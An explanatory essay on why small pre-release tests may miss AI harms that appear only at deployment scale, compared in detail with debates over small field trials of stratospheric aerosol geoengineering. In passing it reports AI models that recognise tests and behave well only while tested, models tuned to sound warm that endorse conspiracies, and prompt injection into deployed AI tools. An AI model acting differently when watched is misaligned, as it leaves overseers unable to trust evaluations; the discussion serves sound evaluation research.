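# Testing AI systems whose dangerous behaviour appears only at full deployment scale

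## When a test says something about full deployment

The release of an AI system is almost always much larger than the tests that precede it. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only at the larger scale, so it is hard to know how far to trust a good test result. For example, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might answer 1,000 test prompts without a harmful reply. Once its developer opens it to the public, it might receive a billion questions a day, which is more than 1,000 every tenth of a second.

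A billion messages a day is, if anything, a low estimate. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of work by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and in November 2026 OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Safety tests are far smaller, with the usual evaluation set containing hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

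### Testing a model and using it

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or the effects it might have. Testers often run the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, and score its replies. Red-teaming is less structured. People search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour, sometimes with the help of other models. Deployment means putting the system into operational use, with real users. These definitions roughly follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes an "evaluation gap" between evaluation and deployment, because results before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards.

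Part of that gap exists because nobody deploys a bare model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the software and instructions around it (the "scaffolding"), and the setting in which people use it. They imagine two clinical systems built on the same model. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, one system returns the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference, because it comes from the scaffolding.

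An experiment in the same paper suggests that developers can't test the scaffolding separately and add up the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions for helping users check an answer. One model's score on that measure rose to the maximum, while another's did not change.

Evaluations also measure both capabilities, which are what a system can do, and dispositions, which are what it tends to do in given circumstances (much of the literature calls these "propensities"). In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it hands out work unfairly even though it could find the best allocation.

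Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also explain why a capability score can't be used as a measure of disposition. In the standard statistical model of test performance, more ability never lowers the chance of success. With a disposition, a system can fail by having too much or too little of it. For example, given a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, a system that is too cautious or too reckless can miss the middle option, which has the highest expected value. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion, and predicted success on new tasks better from capability and disposition together than from either alone. This is decent evidence that the two properties are separate, but the traits were mild and the questions deliberately easy, so it is some way from measuring a tendency to do serious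 harm.

One success is enough to show that a system has a capability. A disposition depends on circumstances, and a tester can only supply those of the test, which may differ from those at full deployment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more an evaluation has to rely on capability.

### Four ways in which deployment is larger

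Full scale means the volume of use, number of interacting copies, real-world powers and duration of operation that a system has once its developer has deployed it as intended. A sub-scale test is smaller in at least one of these respects.

The most obvious problem with the 1,000 prompts is that there are too few of them. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer once in ten million replies. A test of 1,000 prompts has about one chance in 10,000 of catching such an answer, while a billion questions a day produce about a hundred of them. Jones and colleagues use instructions for making chlorine gas as their running example, and note that for the worst risks a single bad output can be catastrophic. Failures can also occur without unusual prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports intermittent safety failures under repeated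 sampling even where benchmark-style results looked satisfactory.

The number of interacting copies can matter even when every copy behaves sensibly. Imagine an AI agent (a system that takes actions with little supervision) that manages people's savings and sells whenever prices drop by 5%. One copy selling does not move the market, so testers who ran one copy would see only prudent investing. But if millions of savers use the same agent, the copies all sell together, which pushes the price down further and triggers more selling.

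Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that let a system act on the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of email, where a system can use its ability to communicate with other people only if it has the infrastructure to send messages. Testing a system without the affordances it will have in deployment can hide even mundane harms. A coding assistant sometimes proposes a command that deletes the wrong folder, which a grader in a test simply marks wrong, but the same mistake destroys files if a company lets the assistant run commands on its servers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that safeguards, too, may never have been tried with the permissions the system has in deployment.

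Duration is probably the hardest feature of full deployment to reproduce in a test. A chatbot that agrees with its users slightly too readily seems pleasant in a half-hour test, but someone who consults it every day for two years may stop checking its advice or lose the habit of deciding alone. It is unclear how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues found little long-term research on the cumulative effects of chatbot use, though early studies are appearing.

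The world around the system also changes over those years, and attackers may invent techniques that testers couldn't have tried before release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025, and calls these attacks invisible to pre-release testing. That seems too strong, because testers can try injected prompts before release.

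A test can match deployment in one respect and fall far short in the others. For example, a week's trial with real email accounts lets the system use email as it could in deployment, but the trial resembles deployment in very little else.

### What a pass is worth

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on a comparison. Call a system dangerous if it would do serious harm at full scale, and safe otherwise. The weight of a pass is then the likelihood ratio

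$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{dangerous})}$$

where the top is the probability that a safe system passes and the bottom is the probability that a dangerous one does. At a ratio of 1, both kinds of system pass equally often and a pass is worth nothing. An informative test is one whose result is clearly more likely if the system is safe than if it is dangerous, or the reverse.

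Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this ratio into a number someone can act on:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{dangerous})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{dangerous}) + P(\text{safe})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}$$

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, and assume for simplicity that safe systems always pass the test. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous. If a dangerous system passes 20% of the time, then 900 safe systems and 20 dangerous ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to 20 in 920, or about 2.2%. The likelihood ratio is 5, because a safe system is five times as likely to pass as a dangerous one.

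If a dangerous system instead passes 99% of the time, 900 safe systems and 99 dangerous ones pass. The chance that a system that passes is dangerous is then 99 in 999, or about 9.9%. It was 10% before the test, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

Under these assumptions safe systems never fail, so a failure would prove danger even with the 99% test, but only one system in the thousand would fail. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the reassuring result is the stronger evidence, at least if the model performed as well as it could. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer questions about biology is probably safe as far as bioweapons go, but one that can answer them will not necessarily help an amateur build a weapon.

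In practice, safe systems fail tests too, which can make passing much less informative even when a test catches most unsafe systems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two invented red-teaming campaigns. Both draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models, but the first also draws it from 10% of acceptable models and the second from 85%. If a model starts with a 10% chance of being unsafe, passing the first campaign lowers that chance to about 1.2%, while passing the second lowers it only to about 6.9%. A developer who reports only the 90% figure omits the rate for acceptable models, which accounts for this difference.

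How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the stakes. Kaur derives the threshold by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the first is a hundred times worse, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. In the example above, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a pass on the better test lowers them to 1 to 45, which is still too high for release.

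All of this assumes the 20% and 99% figures, which have to be estimated somehow. Kaur proposes using a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous property, to measure how often a test procedure catches it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the catch rate. A good control is harder to obtain for danger that appears only at full scale, because the model would have to look harmless in small trials and be known to do harm in large ones.

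There is also a step that no amount of care inside the test can supply. Suppose all the harm sits in one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use. A clean result is then perfectly accurate about the test prompts and, as Kaur shows, puts no upper limit on harm in deployment. To get such a limit someone has to assume, or better, demonstrate, that the two sets of prompts are alike in the ways that matter. When Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (This is less damning than it sounds, since the benchmarks imitate attacks and the queries were mostly ordinary chat.)

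Benchmarks can miss serious errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks may still have measured what they were built to measure. Models that can recognise a test may also behave well only during tests.

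### Three claims that sound alike

"You can't test this at small scale" can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses.

The claim that dangerous behaviour appears only at full scale can mean that no smaller test can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Every result short of full scale is then equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and repeating the test doesn't help. Establishing this requires ruling out every possible smaller test, so failing to think of a good one is not enough. The savings agent looks like a candidate because a single copy behaves the same whether or not full deployment would lead to a crash, but simulations of the market and trials with a few hundred copies would also have to be uninformative.

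If small tests exist but are weak, the situation is much less bleak than if there were none, because weak evidence accumulates. A test that safe systems always pass and dangerous systems pass 99% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so roughly 160 independent passes would be worth one pass on a test with a ratio of 5. If a dangerous model passes for the same reason every time, the passes aren't independent, and repeating the test adds little.

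Or it can mean that good tests exist but cost too much or are themselves dangerous. The surest way to learn whether an agent would misuse a bank's payment system is to give it access to one. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluating some risks may require prompting a model to do dangerous things, including certain weapons development tasks. More money or better containment might remove these obstacles.

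The three readings are easy to confuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that no current test can show that a system lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency, which fits all three. Kaur proves what the paper calls an impossibility theorem about certifying rare harms, but the theorem applies to benchmarks under a fixed budget. The same paper shows that a more discriminating procedure can achieve more with fewer trials. The theorem therefore concerns weak tests and the resources they need, and leaves open whether a better small test exists.

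The comparison with geoengineering comes from proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by releasing particles high in the atmosphere. Climate scientists have argued for years about whether anything short of full deployment would count as a test of these proposals.

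## What small field trials of solar geoengineering can and cannot show

The most researched proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, or SAI. Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, roughly 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny, reflective droplets of sulfuric acid. Large volcanic eruptions do the same thing. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put around 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a couple of years, according to Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection*. The droplets sink out of the stratosphere within a year or so, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them to maintain the cooling. Estimates from climate models vary on how much sulfur dioxide this would take, and Tilmes, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainties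 of SAI efficiency and impacts*, cite a range of 8 to 16 million tonnes a year to cool the planet by 1°C.

### The case that only deployment is a test

In 2010 the climate scientists Alan Robock, Ben Kravitz and Georgiy Stenchikov and the philosopher Martin Bunzl argued in *Science* that nobody could test SAI without implementing it at full scale. They accepted that engineers could test nozzles and measure the droplets that form in the first minutes or hours, but doubted that a small trial could show what happens after that.

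The most interesting of these doubts concerns how droplets grow. When sulfur dioxide enters clean air, much of the resulting acid forms new, small droplets. When it enters air that already holds a cloud of droplets, more of the acid condenses onto the existing ones, and droplets also collide and merge. If eight equal droplets merge into one, the new droplet has twice the radius of each, and the same mass presents half as much area to the sunlight. (Area is only a rough guide to scattering, because droplets with a radius of about 0.3 micrometres scatter light best.) Larger droplets also fall out of the stratosphere sooner. Each tonne released into an existing cloud therefore cools the planet less than a tonne released into clean air, so operators would have to inject more, which makes the droplets grow further. A small release into clean air would not show this effect.

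Recent modelling supports the mechanism but also shows that it is poorly quantified. Tilmes and colleagues ran the same climate model with two schemes for tracking droplet sizes, one with a few broad size classes and one with 20 narrow bins. For each tonne of sulfur dioxide injected, the broad scheme left almost twice as much aerosol in the stratosphere. With the narrow bins, more of the mass ended up in large droplets, and each tonne reflected less sunlight as the injection rate rose. The choice of scheme also changed whether releasing the gas at two points or across the whole tropics left more aerosol in the stratosphere.

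Both schemes had accurately reproduced Pinatubo's effect on sunlight and stratospheric temperature. A single huge injection like Pinatubo is probably the best real-world test available, yet the two schemes still differ by nearly a factor of two on continuous injection. The narrow bins did slightly better on large eruptions, but matching Pinatubo is weak evidence about which scheme to trust for SAI.

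Robock and colleagues also argued that a trial's effects would spread beyond the test region. Some scientists had suggested a test confined to the Arctic. In the group's simulations, an Arctic injection cooled the atmosphere as far south as 30°N, about the latitude of Cairo, and weakened the summer monsoons of Africa and Asia. A much smaller dose would avoid this, but its effect on the climate would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weather. Douglas MacMynowski and colleagues replied in *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011) that a test below full scale could measure the climate's response within a decade. Robock and colleagues thought a test would need to inject about 5 million tonnes a year for ten years, which they warned could reduce the rain that more than two billion people depend on for food.

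Such a test would also be hard to stop. While the droplets hide some of the warming, greenhouse gases keep building up. If the flights end suddenly, the droplets fall out and the hidden warming arrives within years, much faster than it would have without the test. An operator who discovered serious harm would have to wind the test down slowly while the harm continued. Robock and colleagues expected the companies and workers involved to lobby against ending it at all. The difficulty of stopping is a strong objection to a test that hides a lot of warming, but less cooling means a smaller rebound. After a trial that cooled the planet by 0.1°C, roughly 0.1°C would come back.

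### Bunzl's vaccine

Bunzl states the containment problem more generally in a passage that Naomi Klein quotes in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*. He points out that doctors can try a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk, but geoengineering researchers can't "tent off part of the atmosphere", so they have to go straight from a computer model to the whole planet.

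This argument conflates the safety of a trial with its value as evidence. A sealed tent can protect bystanders, but so can a tiny dose. Reflective, an organisation that plans and supports research on stratospheric aerosol injection, calculates that releasing 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide would change the temperature by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree. Ten tonnes is less than 2% of the sulfur dioxide that the world's aircraft emit in a day. But a release too small to affect the monsoon also can't show what a large one would do to it, so Bunzl is right about tests of how the climate responds. If he means that no outdoor trial below full scale is worth running, his argument doesn't support that conclusion.

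Vaccine trials work because people are separate and fairly similar, so 30,000 volunteers can stand in for millions of others. There is only one atmosphere, so a field trial of solar geoengineering, however small the dose, is more like testing a vaccine on one person, which would provide very little evidence about the vaccine.

Even so, medicine is more like geoengineering than Bunzl suggests. Vaccine trials often can't show how much vaccinating most of a population will slow the spread of a disease, or reveal very rare side effects. Health authorities learn these things after the vaccine is in general use.

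### What a small trial could correct

A process test examines one component or mechanism, such as how droplets form. A response test measures how the whole system reacts, such as how much the climate cools. Much of the disagreement over field trials arises because critics mostly have response tests in mind, while defenders mostly have process tests in mind.

In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni make a philosophical case for process tests. Any decision about SAI would rest on climate models, the best tools for projecting its global effects. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes far too large to represent individual droplets, so modellers use simplified formulas for the droplets, which a small trial can check. Not every outdoor trial counts as an experiment in this sense for O'Loughlin and Visioni. Finding out how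 high an aircraft can fly, for example, is a feasibility test, which helps someone plan a deployment but doesn't directly make a climate model more accurate.

O'Loughlin and Visioni also concede that small experiments can't settle most questions about the large-scale climate. Their opponents make a similar point. In a 2025 letter to The Guardian, which O'Loughlin and Visioni quote, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann complained that nobody had shown that field trials could answer "any of the really important questions" about sustained global deployment. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that Pierrehumbert and Mann overlook the role of models. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from parts of the model that a small trial can test.

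Reflective divides the path from aircraft to cooling into seven processes. The released gas mixes into the aircraft's wake, disperses more widely and oxidises into sulfuric acid. The acid forms new droplets or condenses onto existing ones, droplets merge, and the resulting haze reflects sunlight. According to Reflective, scientists understand wake mixing, wider dispersal and the formation of new droplets least well. All three happen early, so errors in estimating them affect the estimates for every later process. Volcanic eruptions are a poor guide to these three processes because they are vastly larger than an aircraft's plume and also carry ash.

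The proposed experiment would release about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide from a modified aircraft, once or twice in each of at least two field seasons. Instrumented aircraft and balloons would then follow the plume for two to four weeks. The first week would mainly show how new droplets form, and later observations would show how they merge. Reflective lists merging among the well-understood processes in its general case for field experiments, but in its description of this experiment it lists merging among the uncertain ones and says that even modest errors in it matter a great deal. This uncertainty is important because merging is part of the growth that worried Robock and colleagues.

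Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI efficacy?* tries to calculate what the experiment would be worth. It breaks the cooling from each tonne into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{cooling}}{\text{injection}} = \frac{\text{haze}}{\text{injection}} \times \frac{\text{cooling}}{\text{haze}}$$

"Haze" here means aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light the droplets block. Four recent climate models put the product of haze per tonne and cooling per unit of haze between 0.10 and 0.12°C for each million tonnes injected per year. These estimates are close because the models that produced more haze per tonne also produced less cooling from that haze, so their differences cancelled out. Reflective sees little physical reason for this pattern. When it paired each model's haze per tonne with every model's cooling per unit of haze, the range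 widened to between 0.07 and 0.17°C.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances of the two factors add if the factors vary independently. Reflective attributes 54% of the variance to the first factor, and 74% of that share to droplet size, so droplet size accounts for about 40% of the total. It estimates that the 10-tonne experiment would remove 60% of the uncertainty about droplet size. Multiplying 40% by 60% gives a reduction of about 24% in the total.

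That number depends heavily on its assumptions. The 60% figure is based on the assumption that the experiment would resolve all of the uncertainty about small droplets and half of it about large ones, and Reflective's own scientists estimated the half by judgement. If the plume thinned out before anyone could measure the large droplets, the same calculation would give a reduction of only 8%. The 24% is also a reduction in variance. The width of the range, which is what most people would take "uncertainty" to mean, would shrink by about 13%.

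Both figures assume that the experiment goes perfectly and that modellers make good use of the results. Reflective admits that no modelling group currently has a systematic procedure for using new measurements to revise a scheme. The calculation also covers only disagreement among existing models, so it would miss any process that they all leave out. Finding such a process might be the best reason to run the experiment, but that benefit is hard to express as a percentage.

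### The unexplored middle

The argument so far has compared very small releases with very large ones. *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Nemet, 2026), a working paper from the La Follette School at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examines the range between them. Nemet compiled a dataset of proposed SAI activities, in which the largest would release about ten billion times as much mass as the smallest. The gap between the largest proposed experiments and plans for early deployment is a factor of ten million.

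Suppose early deployment meant 12 million tonnes a year, roughly what it might take to offset one degree of warming. The largest experiment in the dataset would then release little more than one tonne. Even Reflective's 10-tonne trial would fall in the gap between the two. Nemet argues that researchers could use tests in this range to learn about atmospheric processes, and governments could practise overseeing the technology, while surprises were still manageable. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (2026) identifies six plausible SAI experiments at different scales and argues against sorting trials simply into small and large.

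Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* sets out the most developed proposal for a mid-sized trial. One or two converted wide-body aircraft would release about 250 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a day, for a total of 25,000 tonnes over a season. Researchers want to follow the droplets for months as they spread across a hemisphere, and they could not distinguish a smaller release from the sulfate already there. For comparison, the Ruang volcano in Indonesia released roughly 300,000 tonnes in 2024 with no measurable effect on the climate.

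This experiment partly answers Robock and colleagues on particle growth. The flights are daily, so later releases would enter air that still held droplets from earlier ones, and researchers could watch how the formation of new droplets changes as droplets accumulate. But the whole season would use several hundred times less gas than one year of offsetting 1°C, so the cloud would be thin and modellers would still have to extrapolate to a dense one.

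Reflective estimates that success could cut the uncertainty about cooling per tonne by up to two-thirds. This figure refers to the width of a range across three models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 24%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how strongly the climate responds when droplets block a given amount of sunlight. Neither experiment would cool the planet enough to help reduce that uncertainty, and decades of research have failed to pin down the closely related response to greenhouse gases.

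That would require cooling the planet. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out a research programme for Reflective in phases modelled on clinical trials. The 10-tonne experiment belongs to the first outdoor phase and the 25,000-tonne experiment to the second. The third is "monitored cooling", a slow increase that operators could pause or reverse. Gruener estimates that even reaching a well-informed decision about whether to begin it would take at least ten years and $370 million.

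*We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth*, an opinion piece carried by e-mc2.gr and co-written by Reflective's leader, suggests a cooling of perhaps 0.1°C over five years and compares this phase to monitoring a medicine after it has gone on sale. The comparison supports much of Robock and colleagues' argument, because the first real test of the climate's response would still be a deployment, although a much smaller one than they had in mind.

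### Field trials up to late 2026

Actual trials are nowhere near this scale. A British government funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects, five of which involve outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes only one experiment in the stratosphere, and that experiment would release nothing. A glider would carry milligrams of minerals such as limestone up in a container, expose them there for hours to weeks, and bring them back for analysis. The other four projects deal with sea ice and the brightness of clouds and fog.

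*Exploring Climate Cooling*, a progress report from April (Symes, 2026), describes fieldwork on Arctic ice in Canada and continuing research on cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef. The other three experiments, including the glider, were still at the first stage of planning.

ARIA requires that the effects of any experiment disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and it does not fund the release of toxic material. These rules are sensible for avoiding harm, but they exclude releasing sulfur dioxide, so ARIA's experiments cannot directly observe how sulfuric acid droplets grow over several weeks. A theoretical project that ARIA funds may be more useful than its experiments. The opinion piece says this project aims to work out the minimum scale at which an outdoor experiment could meaningfully reduce the main uncertainties. Nemet calls for much the same research. People have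 argued about field trials for more than fifteen years without a good answer to this question.

Researchers have abandoned several trials that could not have affected the climate. A British team planned to pump about two bathtubs of water up a kilometre-long hose to a balloon and spray it over a disused airfield. Physics World's *geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that the team gave up after long delays and a patent application that some members feared would let opponents accuse the project of seeking profit. Harvard researchers ended SCoPEx, a planned balloon experiment in the stratosphere, in 2024. That May, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a trial that sprayed salt water from a retired aircraft carrier. The council first learned of the project from The New York Times, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation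 Modification (SRM) Primer*. SRM360, which tracks the field, has counted only nine outdoor activities, including some that never went ahead.

Opponents of these trials were mostly worried about what would come next. Pierrehumbert (2017), in *The trouble with geoengineers “hacking the planet”*, accepted that a small experiment posed no physical risk, but called it "mostly a stunt to break the ice" and a first step towards the technology for deployment. If that is right, it weakens the scientific case for the trials as well as the political one, because a test is useful for a decision only if some result would change the decision. If governments or companies would go ahead whatever the droplets do, even a very accurate measurement would be a poor safeguard.

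Small trials have mostly led to cancellations so far, which doesn't look much like a slippery slope to deployment. Experiments between that scale and full deployment could be different. Reflective acknowledges that the aircraft, storage and ground equipment for its 25,000-tonne experiment would approach what deployment needs, and that a decision to run it would probably mean deployment was already under serious consideration. Because of this risk, Nemet recommends "exit ramps", conditions set in advance under which a testing programme must not proceed. Gruener's plan has similar checkpoints between phases, but leaves independent stakeholders to agree the final criteria.

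It is unclear whether such conditions would hold under pressure. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), published in November, reports two studies in which politics and strategic competition tended to outweigh climate concerns in negotiations over deployment, and participants often overlooked scientific experts. According to Prospect, the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million in private money and planned outdoor SAI experiments from April 2026. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

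### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bunzl's argument is much weaker when applied to software. A developer can run a thousand copies of an AI model in a sandbox (a computing environment sealed off from the outside world), let them do damage there, then reset everything and repeat the trial with one thing changed. Climate scientists can't rerun 1991 without the Pinatubo eruption except in a model. A company can also release a system to 1% of its users first, which is closer to a vaccine trial than anything available to geoengineers.

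A sandbox can include only what developers can copy. They can replicate a hospital's computer system, but not the doctors who gradually stop checking the AI's advice. Nobody can isolate part of society for a two-year test either. Reliance on the AI may also make it difficult to withdraw. If the hospital has let its old procedures lapse, switching the AI off could do harm even when leaving it on is also harmful.

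Even if the 10-tonne release showed exactly how droplets grow in clean air, it could still mislead about full deployment, which changes the air that later droplets enter. Widespread use of AI is a fairly close parallel because it can change the conditions in which AI systems operate, for example when AI agents start to deal mostly with other AI agents.

Process tests are harder to use for AI. Climate scientists know roughly how the parts of their problem fit together, so Reflective can multiply 40% by 60% and get an estimate that others can dispute. No comparable formula describes how an AI system's components produce its behaviour in use. The same instructions can affect two models quite differently, as in the experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues. A developer might show that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in a test and still have no reliable way to estimate harm after release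 from that result.

Researchers may doubt that a small plume resembles a large cloud, but they don't have to wonder whether measuring the plume changed its behaviour. A droplet of sulfuric acid grows the same way whether or not an instrumented aircraft is following it. Some AI models, by contrast, can recognise a test, so a developer could run a million sandbox tests and still learn almost nothing about what a dangerous model would do outside the sandbox.

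## How large a test must be to detect an effect

A dangerous system can behave identically in a test and in real use, and still pass because the test was too small. Every test has a detection threshold, the smallest effect or failure rate that it can distinguish from noise or from zero. How quickly this threshold falls as the test grows depends on the kind of harm. Some harms are constant but weak enough to be hidden by ordinary variation, such as a slight loss of monsoon rain. Others are obvious but rare, such as a chatbot giving out instructions for making chlorine gas, and may not happen during the test.

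### Weak effects in a noisy climate

Robock and colleagues cited volcanic eruptions to argue that nobody could detect the effect of a small release of sulfur dioxide. Pinatubo's 20 million tonnes cooled the planet measurably, and the Asian summer monsoon was much weaker the following year. Kasatochi released 1.5 million tonnes in 2008 and Sarychev released about 2 million in 2009, but nobody could distinguish the effect of either eruption on the climate from ordinary weather.

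These eruptions suggest that a single release of 2 million tonnes is too small. They are weaker evidence about a test that repeats the release every year, because random weather variations partly cancel over time while the effect of the droplets persists. MacMynowski, Keith, Caldeira and Shin calculated how much a longer test would help in *Can we test geoengineering?*. They used HadCM3L, a British climate model that simulates the atmosphere and ocean together. They ran twelve simulations of 500 years each, varying the brightness of the model's sun by up to 2% in cycles of 2 to 64 years instead of simulating droplets. The results therefore show only how the climate responds to reduced sunlight, not how droplets grow.

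Their result fits in one formula:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{s\,u\,\sqrt{N}}$$

Here σ is the typical error in the measured response, as a fraction of the response, so σ = 0.25 means an error of about a quarter. The strength of the test is u, the reduction in absorbed sunlight in watts per square metre. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 3.7 watts per square metre. N is the length of the test in years, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the effect divided by the size of the background variation) for one year of testing at 1 watt per square metre. The value of s depends on the quantity being measured.

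For global temperature, s is about 0.83, so a 20-year test at 1 watt per square metre has an error of 1/(0.83 × 1 × 4.47), or about 27%. For rainfall over India, s is only 0.27, so even a 50-year test has an error of about 52%. The table applies the formula to the four quantities in the paper, all at 1 watt per square metre. "Detect" means that the effect reaches 1.65 times its typical error, the usual threshold for 95% confidence.

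| Quantity | s | Error after 20 years | Years to detect | Years to measure within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 27% | 4 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 34% | 6 | 37 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 68% | 25 | 147 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 83% | 37 | 219 |

Weaker tests take much longer. Solving the formula for N gives

$$N = \frac{1}{s^2 u^2 \sigma^2}$$

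so halving the strength of the test quadruples the time it needs. The 20-year temperature test would take 80 years at half a watt. Local effects are worse still. In a single square of the model's grid, a few hundred kilometres across, detecting a change in temperature would take more than 50 years over most of the planet, even at 1 watt.

MacMynowski and colleagues answer Robock's group well on global temperature, since a test well below full scale could detect cooling within a few years. But Robock's group were worried about the loss of monsoon rain, and on that the table mostly supports them. A test at 1 watt is also more than a quarter of what it would take to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, and MacMynowski's group accept that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for it.

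Full deployment wouldn't quickly reveal local effects either. In *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated a deployment that holds warming at 1.5°C and compared the resulting climate with one kept equally warm by having less greenhouse gas. The difference in global rainfall exceeded the noise after 11 years, but in many regions the differences in local temperature and rainfall still had not done so by 2100.

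This is partly reassuring, because a change that nobody can detect is small compared with the variation people already live with. But a farming region could lose a few percent of its average rainfall without anyone being able to prove it, and the lost harvests would still add up.

### Switching the test on and off

The times in the table are for cooling that operators switch on and off in a regular cycle. A small, steady cooling is hard to distinguish from a slight slowdown in greenhouse warming or a natural drift in the climate. If the cooling comes and goes every four years, researchers can look for climate changes that follow the same cycle. The choice of cycle matters because El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, returns every two to seven years and could confuse the results. Real droplets would also blur the signal somewhat because they take months to fall out of the stratosphere,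 whereas the modellers could switch the dimming of the sun on and off at will.

A test with rapid switching could disrupt the monsoon in a way that steady deployment would not, because land cools faster than the ocean and the monsoon depends on the contrast between them. In HadCM3L, a two-year cycle changed Indian rainfall about seven times as much per degree of global cooling as a slow change did. Pinatubo was also a short pulse, so the weak monsoon of 1992 probably overstates how much a sustained deployment would reduce rainfall per degree of cooling.

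Slow feedbacks are a more fundamental limit. A feedback is a change that amplifies or dampens the original one, as when melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs more heat. The simplest model of a warming or cooling planet shows why a short cycle can miss them:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T$$

T is the change in temperature, F is the change in absorbed sunlight, C is the planet's capacity to store heat, and λ combines all the feedbacks into one number. If F stays constant for long enough, T settles at F/λ, so the feedbacks determine the result. If F instead varies in cycles with frequency ω, the temperature swings by

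$$\frac{F}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + C^2\omega^2}}$$

When the cycle is fast, Cω is much larger than λ, so the swing is almost exactly F/(Cω) and barely depends on the feedbacks. Someone who tested this simple planet with rapid cycles would learn how much heat it stores but almost nothing about how far it would eventually cool.

In the real climate, clouds, water vapour and snow respond quickly enough to affect the result of a four-year cycle, but changes in ocean circulation can take far longer. Running the test for 50 years doesn't capture these slow changes, because each cycle reverses before they develop. MacMynowski's group multiply the measured response by about 3.5 to estimate the long-term one. That factor comes from the climate model and depends on the feedbacks that the test can't measure.

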